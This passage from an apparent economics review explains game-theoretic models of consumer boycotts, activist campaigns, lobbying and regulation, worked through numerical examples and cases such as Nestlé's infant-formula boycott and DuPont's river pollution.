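At 50, the large firm would face a strong boycott whatever its rival does, so it pledges to go clean. The small firm knows that converting it is no longer worth the money to the activist. The activist still runs a weak boycott against the small firm, because every customer who switches to the large firm now gets a clean product. The small firm accepts the boycott because going clean would cost it more. With Innes's numbers, the weak boycott moves fewer than one customer in a thousand.

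At 58, the activist would leave two dirty firms alone, but it would attack the large firm if the small one were clean. It therefore approaches the large firm first. If the large firm refuses, the small firm pledges to trigger a boycott of its rival. The large firm then gives in quickly and pays w as well as e. If w is small, the large firm prefers this outcome to pledging first, which would leave it competing with a cheaper, dirty rival. If w is large, the large firm pledges first, and the small firm faces the weak boycott instead.

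This part of the argument is fragile because it depends on how an indifferent firm responds. If the activist approached the small firm first, that firm would earn the same whether both firms pledged or neither did. Innes assumes that an indifferent firm refuses. If it agreed, both firms would pledge and no boycott would take place.

In this example, boycotts occur only when a strong boycott costs between about 45 and 61 and the firms differ in size. If each firm served 50 customers, the activist would gain 53 from converting the last dirty firm, whichever it was, so either both firms would pledge or neither would.

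If firms could not make their pledges believable, for example by installing the technology early or posting a bond, the activist would have to run a strong boycott against the large firm at a cost of 40 or 50, and the small firm would stay dirty.

Innes compared 109 American boycott targets from 1988 to 1995 with about 15,800 listed companies. About 45 percent of the targets ranked first in their industry, compared with 3 percent of all the companies. Five of the six boycotts known to have lasted less than six months were against industry leaders, as the model predicts. But 44 percent of the longer boycotts also targeted leaders, whereas the model predicts long boycotts only against smaller firms. Innes suggests this is because real customers can buy less of a product altogether, so a lasting boycott of a leader reduces dirty production even if no rival is clean. The six short boycotts are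 also a tiny sample, and many others probably went unreported.

Innes expects "safety in numbers" in industries with many small firms, whereas Egorov and Harstad expect more boycotts in competitive industries. Innes's prediction is about the size of firms, while Egorov and Harstad's is about how easily customers can switch between them. If the example had ten equal firms, the activist would gain only about 10 by converting one. It would not target any of them unless close substitutes reduced the cost of a strong boycott from 50 to below 10. The ideal target is a firm like Shell, which has many customers and sells nearly the same product as its rivals.

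An activist can gain more leverage by boycotting a whole company over one of its products, as PETA did with McDonald's over chickens. Innes expects such companies to settle before a boycott begins.

### Profiting from a rival's boycott

In Innes's model, a small firm may pledge in order to expose its rival. Haan (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts*, finds that the threat of boycotts can even raise both firms' expected profits. He uses Hotelling's model, in which two firms stand at opposite ends of a street and customers live along it. A firm that does more of what consumers want has higher costs per unit but a lower chance of a boycott. Each firm complies more when the boycott would be stronger.

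An example shows how a threat can be profitable. Suppose there are 100 customers, and walking the full length of the street costs a customer 3. Without a boycott, each firm serves half the customers at a margin of 3 and earns 150. Suppose a boycott then makes one firm's product feel 3 more expensive to everyone. The target cuts its price but keeps only a third of the customers, at a margin of 2, and earns 67. Its rival raises its price, serves the other two thirds at a margin of 4 and earns 267.

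The target loses 83, while the rival gains 117 because it sells more units and earns more on each one. If each firm is equally likely to be the target, its expected profit is 167, more than the 150 it would earn if boycotts were impossible.

This challenges Baron and Diermeier's argument that threats of harm drive investment out of an industry, but it depends on boycotters buying from the rival. If they stop buying altogether, the rival gains much less.

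Haan finds that the effect of more competition is ambiguous. If the firms in the example are closer substitutes, so that walking the length of the street costs only 1.5, each firm earns 75 without a boycott and about 8 as the target. The target loses 89 percent of its profit instead of 56 percent, which is the danger that Egorov and Harstad emphasise. But it loses less money, 67 instead of 83, so it has less reason to spend on avoiding a boycott.

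### Why would anyone join?

A company with a million customers won't notice if one of them leaves. John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, start from this problem. Each person's effect is tiny, and anyone who keeps buying still benefits if the boycott succeeds. According to Peck (2016), in *Temporary Boycotts as Self-Fulfilling Disruptions of Markets*, they find that a consumer joins only in one of four cases:

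- the consumer really can affect the firm's decision;
- the consumer wrongly believes this;
- the consumer is extremely altruistic;
- the consumer gets something from taking part, such as a clean conscience.

*Why We Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) studied a real boycott of a multinational over its factory closures. Consumers who thought the closures egregious were more likely to boycott the firm, but only a minority of them did, which suggests that anger alone isn't enough. Participation also depended on whether consumers wanted to make a difference, whether boycotting would make them feel better about themselves, whether they accepted arguments against it, and how hard it would be to give up the product. An easy substitute makes the product easier to give up but doesn't address the other factors.

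Peck's model explains how buyers with no moral motive might boycott a product. If all buyers refuse to buy a new product, the seller can't learn how strong demand is and may lower the price later, so each buyer who expects the others to wait has a reason to wait too. Peck mentions Kindle owners who tried to boycott e-books costing more than $10. The model fits campaigns against high prices much better than campaigns to save forests.

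Another reason to join a boycott is to impress other people. Glazer, Kanniainen and Poutvaara (2008), in *Firms' Ethics, Consumer Boycotts, and Signalling*, divide buyers into those who care about a firm's conduct and those who don't. Moral buyers refuse to buy from an unethical firm. Indifferent buyers face social pressure if they buy from one, so some of them join the boycott to look moral. If only one of two firms is ethical, its price is higher by exactly the amount an indifferent buyer would pay to avoid this pressure.

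Suppose there are 50 moral and 100 indifferent buyers, nobody would pay more than 9 for the product, and social pressure is equivalent to a cost of 3. By Glazer and colleagues' formulas, the ethical firm charges 4 and sells 67 units, while the other charges 1 and sells 17. Of the ethical firm's 67 customers, 39 are indifferent to its conduct. The effect is weaker for products that others don't see, because buying them reveals little about the buyer.

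If neither firm is ethical, the moral buyers leave the market. This can trap the firms in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ethical conduct costs a firm 120. The table shows each firm's profit, using the same numbers.

| | Firm B is ethical | Firm B is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is ethical | A: 30, B: 30 | A: 147, B: 17 |
| Firm A is unethical | A: 17, B: 147 | A: 44, B: 44 |

Each firm earns more by being ethical, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither were ethical. A firm that improved alone lost business in the earlier example of industry-wide standards, but here it gains some. The outcome depends on whether enough customers will pay for the improvement or to be seen supporting it.

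#### Heavy users and tipping points

The number of customers who join a boycott is a poor guide to how much it hurts the firm. Philippe Delacote, an environmental economist, pointed out in 2009 that heavy users hurt a firm most by leaving but find leaving hardest. Suppose a firm has 50 heavy users who each spend $8 a week and 50 light users who each spend $2, for a weekly revenue of $500. Ten people in each group support a boycott and would give up to $2 worth of enjoyment a week to join it. If customers who leave lose enjoyment worth half of what they spend, the light users who support the boycott would lose $1 worth and join, while the heavy users who support it would lose $4 worth and stay. The firm loses 10 percent of its customers but only $20 a week, or 4 percent of its revenue.

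If a rival's product is nearly as good, leaving costs a customer only a tenth of what they spend. The ten heavy users would then lose only $0.80 each, so they join the boycott too. The share of customers boycotting doubles to 20 percent, while the share of revenue lost rises fivefold, also to 20 percent. A close substitute therefore matters most for the customers who spend the most.

People may also be more willing to join a boycott that others have joined. In 2008 Daniel Diermeier and Jan Van Mieghem modelled boycotts as a partly random process in which each consumer's decision depends on how many others are taking part. Such a process can have a tipping point. Suppose joining leaves each supporter worse off by 1 unit, but taking part is worth 0.05 units for every percent of customers who have joined. Below 20 percent participation, people drop out and the boycott fades. Above 20 percent,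 it grows until all its supporters have joined. If a better substitute halves the loss from joining, the tipping point falls to 10 percent. Early publicity can then decide whether a boycott grows or fades, and two equally popular causes may end up with boycotts of very different sizes.

### Leaving or voting

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare boycotts, selling shares and shareholder voting as ways to change a firm. They assume many small competing firms, each of which can pay a fixed cost to stop polluting. People give some weight, possibly zero, to how their decisions affect everyone else. Shareholders own a little of every firm, and their votes are binding.

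Under these assumptions, if most shareholders care even slightly about others, they vote for a clean-up exactly when its benefits exceed its cost. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The pollution caused an estimated $350 million in damage. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost about 19 cents from the clean-up, while society as a whole would have gained $331 million. Someone who owned 20 percent of DuPont would have lost $3.8 million, and would have needed to care much more about others to vote for the clean-up.

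A vote also binds the shareholders who lose it, so nobody can free-ride. In a boycott, only those who join pay the higher price of clean goods. Selfish customers undo part of the effect, because they buy more from dirty firms when prices there fall. If a fraction v of customers boycott dirty firms, the fraction of firms that become clean is

v − a·v(1 − v),

where a is larger when cleaning up is expensive or when other customers readily respond to lower prices. With a = 0.5, a boycott by 40 percent of customers makes only 28 percent of firms clean.

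Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's results imply that in an industry of firms like DuPont, nobody boycotts unless some buyers give other people's welfare at least 4 percent of the weight they give their own. *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, cites experiments in which the average weight was about 25 percent, well above that threshold. At that weight, a boycott is possible once pollution does three times as much damage as it would cost to prevent, and DuPont's did 18 times as much. However, even buyers who care enough may each wait for others to start. A boycott can also push firms into a clean-up that costs more than it is worth.

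The main objection to the case for voting is that real shareholders have much less power than those in the model. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that American shareholder proposals are not binding and that managers can keep many of them off the ballot. Walmart did this in 2014 with a Trinity Church proposal about the sale of products such as assault weapons. Voting is also useless against a private company or one with a controlling owner. If most shareholders are selfish, voting achieves nothing, and boycotts do better even in the model.

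The model also takes people's values as given, whereas boycotts can change them. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of the 1955 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which taught other Americans about the harm segregation did. King's work on media attention suggests that a boycott can succeed even if few customers leave.

The comparison changes again if the firm has no competitors. Suppose a monopolist earns 1 from each of 100 customers, 30 of them will boycott it unless it cleans up, and cleaning up costs a fixed 20. The firm pays the 20 to avoid losing 30. Its best price stays the same because the cost does not depend on how much it sells. The 30 customers get the cleanup without paying more or giving anything up, as long as the firm believes they would go without its product.

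## Long boycotts as wars of attrition, with and without a regulator

In most of the games described so far, the conflict ends after the firm answers a demand once or twice. But Citigroup held out for three years, and Nestlé for more than six. Such conflicts look more like a war of attrition, a contest that hurts both sides while it lasts and that the first to give in loses. Egorov and Harstad model boycotts this way and add a regulator who can end the boycott by imposing the demanded change on the firm. Any player can act at any moment. They start with two players at a time.

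### A firm and a regulator

The model is simpler at first without the activist. If the firm self-regulates, it pays c a year from then on, and the regulator, who wants the change, gains s a year. If the regulator imposes the change instead, the firm pays c + k because of the paperwork, and the regulator gains only s − q because it pays for inspections. Both therefore prefer self-regulation to imposed regulation. But if the regulator expected the firm to act soon, it would wait, and the firm has no reason to change if the regulator only waits.

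The equilibrium is again in mixed strategies, but each player now has a concession rate φ, the chance per unit of time that it acts. A regulator who waits forgoes s − q a year. In return, it has a chance φF each year that the firm self-regulates, which is better for the regulator by q a year forever, or q/i in today's money at a discount rate of i. It is indifferent when φF × q/i = s − q. The firm saves c a year by waiting but runs a risk φR of paying an extra k a year forever, so it is indifferent when φR × k/i = c. Rearranging gives

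φF = i(s − q)/q and φR = ic/k.

Suppose i = 5 percent, s = 3, q = 1, c = 2 and k = 1. Each player then acts at a rate of 10 percent a year. Their combined rate is 20 percent, so the expected delay is 1/0.2 = 5 years, and regulation is as likely as self-regulation.

If regulating costs the regulator more (q = 2), the firm's rate drops to 2.5 percent, the expected delay grows to 8 years, and the regulator imposes the change 80 percent of the time. The higher cost thus makes regulation more likely, because the firm exploits the regulator's reluctance by stalling.

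Regulation can also fail in practice. In 2010 San Francisco banned free toys with unhealthy children's meals, and Egorov and Harstad note that McDonald's got around the ban by charging 10 cents for the toy.

### A firm and an activist

Unlike a regulator, an activist can't impose anything but can run a boycott. In Egorov and Harstad (2017), each side privately learns how well it can bear the boycott, and the cost of continuing rises over time.

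The formulas come from a model in which the boycott costs the firm t/θ per period after t periods. Only the firm knows θ, its staying power, which follows an exponential distribution with mean λF, so most firms have little staying power and a few have a lot. The activist's costs rise in the same way, with mean staying power λA. If the firm gives in, it pays c per period forever and the activist gains b. If the activist gives up, it loses l per period, perhaps because donors are disappointed.

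By holding out a little longer, the firm postpones paying c. It also has a chance φA per period that the activist gives up, which would save it c forever, worth c/i. So it gives in once the boycott costs it c(1 + φA/i) per period. A firm with staying power θ gets there after θc(1 + φA/i) periods. With an exponential distribution, the rate at which firms give in is one divided by the average time they take:

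φF = 1/(cλF(1 + φA/i)).

An activist that continues postpones the loss l and has a chance φF per period of winning, which is better than giving up by (b + l)/i. It gives up once its costs reach l + φF(b + l)/i, so

φA = 1/(λA(l + φF(b + l)/i)).

Each rate depends on the other, so we have to solve the two equations together. The boycott succeeds with probability φF/(φF + φA) and lasts 1/(φF + φA) periods on average. The first row of the table sets i, c, λF, λA and l to 1 and b to 2, and each of the other rows changes one number.

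| Case | φF | φA | Chance of success | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.77 | 0.30 | 72% | 0.93 |
| Boycott twice as costly to the firm (λF = 0.5) | 1.72 | 0.16 | 91% | 0.53 |
| Change worth twice as much to the activist (b = 4) | 0.84 | 0.19 | 81% | 0.97 |
| Change twice as costly to the firm (c = 2) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 40% | 1.20 |

(A discount rate of 1 makes a period about 20 years long at 5 percent a year, so the lengths are only useful for comparing the rows.)

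As most people would expect, a more harmful boycott succeeds more often and sooner, partly because the activist is less inclined to give up when it sees that the firm is likely to concede.

In the 2015 working paper, by contrast, the activist and the firm know each other's costs, which stay the same over time. If the boycott costs the firm h and the activist g per period, the activist is indifferent when φF × b/i = g, and the firm is indifferent when φA × c/i = h − c. These conditions leave out any reputation the firm recovers when the activist calls off the boycott. With i = c = g = 1 and b = h = 2, the boycott succeeds a third of the time. Doubling h, the harm to the firm, cuts this to 14 percent, while doubling b, the value of the change to the activist, cuts it to 20 percent.

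A firm that suffers more from a boycott will keep fighting only if the activist is likelier to give up soon, so in equilibrium the activist must give up faster. Egorov and Harstad acknowledge that mixed strategies often produce counterintuitive results like this. Private information removes the problem because firms no longer have to be indifferent between giving in and fighting on. Weak firms give in early and strong ones late.

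The models with and without a regulator make different predictions about who wins. In both, however, boycotts last longer when the change activists demand matters more to either side, and end sooner when the boycott does the firm more harm. The predictions about length are therefore more reliable than those about success.

The working paper also covers the time before a boycott. Suppose that launching one immediately damages the firm's reputation by H a year and gives the activist publicity worth 1 a year. With i at 5 percent, c = 2, b = 5 and H = 4, the activist launches at a rate of ic/H = 2.5 percent a year and the firm self-regulates at 1.25 percent, so the boycott comes first two times in three. If the firm's reputation is more valuable and H is 8, the boycott comes first only half the time. Egorov and Harstad use this result to explain why companies with famous brands often improve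 before anyone boycotts them.

### All three together

In the three-player game, the firm worries about both the activist and the regulator. The next table uses the working paper's formulas and the numbers from the regulator's example. The added assumptions are that the change is worth 5 a year to the activist, that a boycott costs the activist 1 a year, and that launching one costs the activist the equivalent of 0.2 a year.

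| Stage | Firm self-regulates (per year) | Regulator steps in (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before a boycott | 10% | 6% |
| During a boycott | 10% | 15% |
| After the activist gives up | 10% | 10% |

The regulator in this model doesn't care about the boycott, so the same 10 percent chance of self-regulation keeps it willing to wait at every stage. But the activist will pay for a boycott only if it makes the change more likely. Since the firm is no more likely to self-regulate during a boycott, the regulator must be more likely to act.

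This argument shows what must be true in equilibrium, but it doesn't explain why the regulator would act faster during a boycott, since the regulator is indifferent throughout. Egorov and Harstad also describe another equilibrium with the same overall chance of change during a boycott, in which the regulator stays out and the firm self-regulates at a rate of 25 percent a year. And if the regulator disliked boycotts, the firm would have to self-regulate faster during one for the regulator to remain willing to wait. So the model gives better support to the claim that boycotts speed up change than to the claim that the change will come from the regulator.

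Egorov and Harstad call activism and public regulation strategic substitutes, meaning that more of one leads to less of the other. A firm that waits saves c = 2 a year, and in equilibrium its expected losses from boycotts and regulation equal this saving. If the activist can boycott repeatedly and launching costs it nothing, then with H = 4 the activist launches at a rate of 2.5 percent a year when the regulator is inactive, 1.25 percent when the regulator steps in at 5 percent a year, and not at all when the regulator steps in at 10 percent. If the expected losses together exceeded the saving, the firm would self-regulate at once, and neither the activist nor the regulator would need to act. An activist also has less to lose by calling off a boycott when a regulator may still act.

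The regulator also changes who benefits from the firm's ability to self-regulate. Without a regulator, this ability hurts the firm, because an activist has no reason to put pressure on a firm that can't change. With a regulator, a firm that can't self-regulate faces regulation immediately, at a cost of 3 a year, while a firm that can has an expected loss equivalent to only 2 a year. The activist would receive 5 a year from the start if the firm couldn't self-regulate. If the firm can, the activist has to wait five years on average, so the change is worth 20 percent less to it. The regulator neither gains nor loses, because the delay cancels out everything it hoped to save on inspections.

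### Nestlé and the model's premises

Egorov and Harstad present Nestlé as a case in which activists couldn't get the firm to change but did prompt governments to act. In July 1977 activists at the University of Minnesota launched a boycott over the company's promotion of infant formula in poor countries, where many parents diluted it to make it last or mixed it with dirty water. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Action for Corporate Accountability*, they chose Nestlé because it had 60 percent of the formula market in those countries. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* adds that Nestlé also sold household products, such as coffee, which made a boycott easy to organise.

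The boycott spread to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1978, and to Britain, Sweden and Germany in 1980. In 1981 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code restricting the marketing of formula, with only the United States voting against. The industry had lobbied hard to weaken the code. *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* reports that the industry's trade association hired a former assistant director-general of the WHO to help.

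The code was voluntary, and by the end of 1983 only 25 of the WHO's 157 members had national versions, according to McGraw Hill's textbook case *Nestlé*. Nestlé told its staff to follow the code and set up an audit commission under Edmund Muskie, a former US secretary of state. Muskie praised the company at a press conference in October 1982 but admitted under questioning that "we do not monitor the field", as Multinational Monitor (1982) reported. The same day, the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT), which ran the American boycott, announced it had found 30 violations. In January 1984 the two sides issued a joint statement. The activists suspended the boycott, watched the company for six months and ended the boycott on 4 October, according to the Commons Library.

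Corporate Accountability, INFACT's successor, disagrees with Egorov and Harstad about the result. In *Nestlé*, it describes the boycott as the first to make a major corporation heed the global public and commit to major changes. The dates support this account, because Nestlé signed up to the code when most governments had done nothing. India, Egorov and Harstad's example of a government that stepped in, effectively banned the promotions only in 2003. But Egorov and Harstad argue that Nestlé took no *credible* voluntary action, and in 1989 activists restarted the boycott, saying that the company was still breaking the code.

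In the model, self-regulation is irreversible, so this could not happen. Nestlé's promise needed constant checking, but in 1985 INFACT turned to a new campaign against General Electric. The staff who wanted to keep working on infant formula had to leave and form their own group.

Backsliding would also weaken a firm's position with a regulator. In the first example, self-regulation was worth 3 a year to the regulator and regulation was worth 2. If the regulator expects some backsliding and values self-regulation at 2.5, the firm has to self-regulate at a rate of 20 percent a year instead of 10 to keep the regulator waiting. If the regulator values self-regulation at 2 or less, it acts at once and the firm can't stall.

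The basic model also allows only one boycott, whereas Nestlé faced two. Egorov and Harstad next allow repeated boycotts, starting with the case where there is no regulator and the activist can launch a boycott at no cost. This version has many equilibria. In one, the firm self-regulates at a rate of 10 percent a year in quiet times and 13 percent during a boycott, while in another the rates are 2 percent and 3.4 percent. The model therefore still predicts that a boycott makes the firm self-regulate faster, but it doesn't predict the rate in quiet times. If launching has a net cost, the activist never launches a boycott in this version, which doesn't fit Nestlé's opponents.

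The third premise is that the regulator wants the change enough to step in, so that s is greater than q. A regulator like the British government in the Brent Spar affair, or one who generally favours industry, would never step in, and the firm would face only the activist. In Nestlé's case, the WHO wanted the change but could only recommend it, and the decision was up to more than 150 governments.

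The model leaves out activists' ability to lobby regulators. Consumer groups started lobbying the WHO about infant formula in 1972, five years before the boycott, so we can't tell how much of the WHO's code was due to the boycott.

### When public opinion shifts

Egorov and Harstad's model omits outside events, like Citigroup's Enron scandal, that could change the course of a fight. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski 2023, published in the Journal of Economic Theory in 2025) focuses on such events. Both sides can see current conditions, but neither knows how they will change. Each side fights until conditions become bad enough for it, then surrenders.

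Suppose an index of public opinion starts at 0 and typically moves about 10 points a year, up or down. Winning is worth 14 to each side. At 0, fighting costs each side 3 a year, and each point against a side adds 0.15 to its yearly cost and takes 0.15 off its opponent's. By Gieczewski's formulas, without discounting, the firm gives in when opinion has moved 10 points against it, and the activist gives up when opinion has moved 10 points in the firm's favor. From 0, each side wins half the time, and the fight lasts a year on average. If a scandal moves opinion 5 points against the firm, the activist's chance of winning rises to 75 percent and the expected remaining length falls to nine months.

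This equilibrium is unique, and the side that cares more about winning is more likely to win, even without private information. Both sides also have a reason to fight, because each expects a net gain of 4 at the start. In the 2015 model, an activist in a boycott expects to gain nothing.

The models also differ in how long boycotts last. With constant concession rates, a boycott three years old is as likely to end next month as a new one, so the shortest boycotts are the most common. In Gieczewski's model, few boycotts end immediately because opinion takes time to change, and intermediate lengths are the most common. Data on enough boycotts could distinguish the two models, but it would have to include the many short boycotts that newspapers don't report.

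Another test is whether the boycott would end if the firm disclosed its finances. It might end at once if each side is holding out because it doubts the other's staying power, but it would continue if each side is hoping its luck will turn.

The kind of change affects whether the players can predict who will quit first. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, also let conditions change at random, and find that no equilibrium has mixed strategies if the players would get different payoffs from quitting. In their model a change affects both sides alike, as a recession might, and Gieczewski notes that everyone then knows in advance who will quit first. When he combines both kinds of change, either side can again be the first to quit.

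A more serious worry for boycotts is that Gieczewski's proof of a single equilibrium assumes conditions don't tend to drift back to the middle, whereas public anger often fades.

Gieczewski also lets the firm concede part of the demand and fight over the rest. Suppose a company in Nestlé's position faces two demands. Ending advertisements to mothers would cost the firm 3 and is worth 10 to the activist, while ending free supplies to hospitals would cost the firm 11 and is worth 4 to the activist. If the firm ends the advertisements, the activist has only 4 left to fight for, while the firm has 11. With opinion at 0, the activist then gives up at once. The firm keeps 11 and the activist gets 10, instead of an expected 4 each.

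If each demand were worth 7 to both sides and the firm conceded one, the fight over the other would continue and the firm's expected gain would fall from 4 to about 1.9. A partial concession helps the firm only if it weakens the activist's will to fight more than it weakens the firm's.

Nestlé conceded in stages. According to McGraw Hill, it had stopped advertising formula to consumers by 1978 but kept its market share in poor countries. This suggests that the concession did its business little harm, but it wasn't enough to end the first boycott. The second boycott was about the remaining practice of supplying free formula in maternity wards.

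### The United States and Europe

Egorov and Harstad use their model to explain why boycotts seem more common in the United States and public regulation more common in Europe. In an LSE article, they argue that American firms face more competition because their home market is so large, and that boycotts work best where competition is strong. European markets are smaller and divided by language and law, so regulators handle more disputes. American airlines are an exception because four companies dominate the market. Egorov and Harstad note that boycotts of these airlines rarely gain support, even after staff dragged a passenger from a flight.

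They offer this as an illustration, and it would not work as a test because they don't count boycotts or regulations in either the United States or Europe. They also describe air travel as much more competitive in Europe, which should make boycotts of European airlines fairly common, but they don't mention any.

In the model, lowering European governments' cost of regulating would reduce the share of changes that come from the regulator. If q falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first example, firms self-regulate at 25 percent a year, and the regulator's share drops from 50 to 29 percent. To get more public regulation in Europe, we have to assume instead that European regulators are active and American ones mostly aren't, so that the game has three players in Europe and two in the United States.

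Infant formula fits this version quite well. The boycott began in the United States, which cast the only vote against the code, and Canada was among the first countries to join. *High rates of International Code violations* reports that as of 2022 neither country had any legal measures to enforce the code. The Brent Spar boycott also seems to fit, even though it was strongest in Germany, because the government that had approved the dumping was British and German drivers had no vote in Britain.

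## Activists facing a regulator influenced by industry

Greenpeace thought the British government was wrong to approve the sinking of the Brent Spar. A regulator may let a firm do something that activists oppose for several reasons. It may be slow, like the unbiased regulator in Egorov and Harstad's model, which waits in the hope that the firm will act first. It may not know about the harm. It may have investigated and honestly concluded that no rule is needed. Or the industry may have captured it, meaning that it gives the industry's interests more weight than other people's.

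*The Rise of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2019) models capture as extra weight, α, that a regulator puts on the firm's profit. An unbiased regulator weighs each dollar of profit the same as a dollar gained or lost by anyone else, while a captured one counts it as 1 + α dollars. Suppose a project earns the firm 10 and costs other people 16. An unbiased regulator that knows the cost rejects the project, while a regulator with α = 0.6 counts the profit as 16 and approves it. A regulator with α = 0 might also approve it if it mistakenly thought the cost was only 8. Better information would change that regulator's decision, but not the captured regulator's, because the captured regulator already knows about the harm.

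### A project that needs approval

The game has four steps:

1. The firm decides how much to spend on lobbying, before anyone knows whether its project is harmful.
2. The regulator learns the truth and approves or rejects the project.
3. If the regulator approves, the activist, which has only a rough estimate of the harm, decides whether to prepare a campaign.
4. The firm drops the project or goes ahead and faces the campaign.

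In the working-paper version of *A Theory of NGO Activism*, Daubanes and Rochet (2016) assume that a campaign does some lasting damage even to a firm that gives in. If at least 1/17 of the damage remains, the activist either stays out or prepares a campaign so threatening that the firm drops the project at once. The model therefore predicts that campaigns never actually take place, and they acknowledge that the Rainforest Action Network's fight with Citigroup is an exception.

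Suppose that a project is worth 10 to the firm and costs everyone else 4 if it is good and 16 if it is bad, and that one project in four is bad. The firm can spend 1.5 on lobbying to get bad projects approved, and it will do so because it gains an extra 10 a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average. Lobbying reduces society's average gain per project from 4.5 to 1.5, because approving the bad projects causes an average net loss of 1.5 and the lobbying itself uses up another 1.5.

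The example also includes an activist that can stop a project by spending 2 on preparations. An unbiased activist opposes a project if it expects the harm to exceed 12, which is the lost profit of 10 plus the 2 spent on preparations. A radical activist that counts a dollar of profit as 60 cents opposes a project if it expects the harm to exceed 8. The table uses Daubanes and Rochet's formulas, with errors that follow a bell curve. The percentages show what the activist would do if the regulator approved every project.

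| Activist | Typical error in its estimate | Bad projects opposed | Good projects opposed | Does the firm lobby? | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | Yes | 1.5 |
| Unbiased | 4 | 82% | 2% | No | 4.5 |
| Unbiased | 8 | 33% | 3% | Yes | 1.7 |
| Radical | 8 | 68% | 15% | No | 4.5 |
| Radical | 20 | 35% | 16% | Yes | 0.9 |

Lobbying is not worthwhile for the firm if the activist would block more than 40 percent of bad projects. In the second row, the firm therefore does not lobby, and the regulator rejects the bad projects. The activist sees that the firm has not lobbied, so it trusts the regulator's approvals and does nothing, and society gets the full 4.5.

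The radical activist with a typical error of 8 does better than the unbiased one with the same error because it objects more readily, which is enough to deter lobbying. With an error of 20, the radical activist no longer deters lobbying, and it blocks so many good projects that society would be better off without it.

Opposition therefore occurs only if influence is cheap relative to the size of the project and the activist knows too little to deter lobbying. The possibility of opposition always raises welfare if it deters lobbying. If it doesn't deter lobbying, opposition raises welfare only if stopping a bad project costs less than the net harm avoided (here, 2 compared with 6) and the activist's information is good enough.

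Transparency helps, but it can also lead the activist to oppose more good projects. If the unbiased activist's typical error falls from 12 to 8, it opposes 33 percent of bad projects instead of 10 percent, but also 3 percent of good ones instead of 1 percent. An activist that knows almost nothing rarely objects, so when it first gets useful information, it objects more often and is sometimes wrong.

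Lobbying is harder for the activist to deter when the project is larger. If the project is ten times as large and influence costs the same, the activist has to block more than 94 percent of bad projects to deter lobbying. Making influence more expensive can backfire. If its price rises from 1.5 to 2.4, the firm still lobbies, because it gains 2.5, and society loses another 0.9. Daubanes and Rochet suggest that something like this happened when American banks lobbied more after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

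The weakest assumption is probably that activists can see the lobbying. If they couldn't, and they trusted every approval, the firm would have a reason to lobby in secret.

### Two flawed watchdogs

An earlier version, *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013), concerns a firm that has to be made to do something, such as dismantle an oil platform. The activists know less than the regulator, but nobody can pay them to drop a demand. The regulator moves first and knows that activists may step in if it does nothing.

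Suppose dismantling a platform costs the firm 10. The work is worth 16 to the rest of society for half of all platforms and 6 for the other half. The captured regulator counts the firm's costs double, so on its own it never orders the work. The activist demands dismantling 60 percent of the time when it is worthwhile and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. Using a campaign to force the firm to act costs society an extra 4.

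| Who oversees the firm | Society's gain, worthwhile cases | Society's gain, other cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured regulator alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activist alone | 1.2 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Both | 6 | −1.6 | 2.2 |

The activist and the regulator do fairly well together, although the activist alone makes things worse and the regulator alone achieves nothing. In a worthwhile case, the regulator thinks that ordering the work would lose 4 (16 minus twice 10). If it does nothing, it faces a 60 percent chance of losing 8, an expected loss of 4.8, because the work then happens anyway after a costly campaign. The regulator therefore prefers to order the work, so worthwhile work always gets done even though the activist is right only 60 percent of the time.

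This stops working if capture is too severe. If the regulator counted the firm's costs four times, the activist would have to recognise 86 percent of worthwhile cases. Daubanes and Rochet also point out that a thoughtful activist would learn from the regulator's silence. If the regulator usually orders worthwhile work, a platform it leaves alone is probably not worth dismantling. Activists who reason this way campaign less and so discipline the regulator less.

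### Lobbying and criticism, 2002 to 2014

For the published article, Daubanes and Rochet collected 5,004 critical reports by 268 American activist groups about 738 American companies, and compared them with lobbying by nine economic sectors. Each year, the average sector spent $268 million on lobbying and attracted 43 reports. When a sector's lobbying rose by $100 million, activists published about 13 more critical reports about it that year. An increase of 50 reports was associated with $32 million less lobbying the following year.

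Both results fit the theory that lobbying provokes activists and activists deter lobbying, though Daubanes and Rochet call the evidence "only suggestive". A banking bill in Congress could produce much the same figures even if activists deterred nobody. Banks would lobby and activists would write about them while Congress considered the bill, and the lobbying would fall a year later, once the bill was settled. The previous year's rise in lobbying also had no clear link with criticism, so the data don't show that the lobbying came first. The data don't measure capture either, since a firm can lobby hard without influencing its regulator.

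### Pressing firms in order to change the law

An activist may want a law as well as a change in one firm's conduct, and a firm that has already given in can be a useful ally because it prefers that its rivals have to improve too. Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant develop this idea in a 2015 working paper, *Linking Public and Private Politics*. Daubanes and Rochet cite the paper for the result that activists' opposition is likely to reduce an industry's later influence on regulation.

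The two competing firms from the section on industry-wide standards show why. The change costs each firm 1, and a firm that changes alone loses another 4 in business to its rival. At first, both firms oppose a law requiring the change, because each would lose 1. Once the activist has forced one firm to change, that firm would gain 4 from the law and its rival would lose 5, so their combined loss from the law falls from 2 to 1. If the activist also keeps up a campaign that costs the rival 3 for as long as it refuses to change, the rival would lose only 2 from the law. The converted firm then has more reason to lobby for the law than its rival has to lobby against it.

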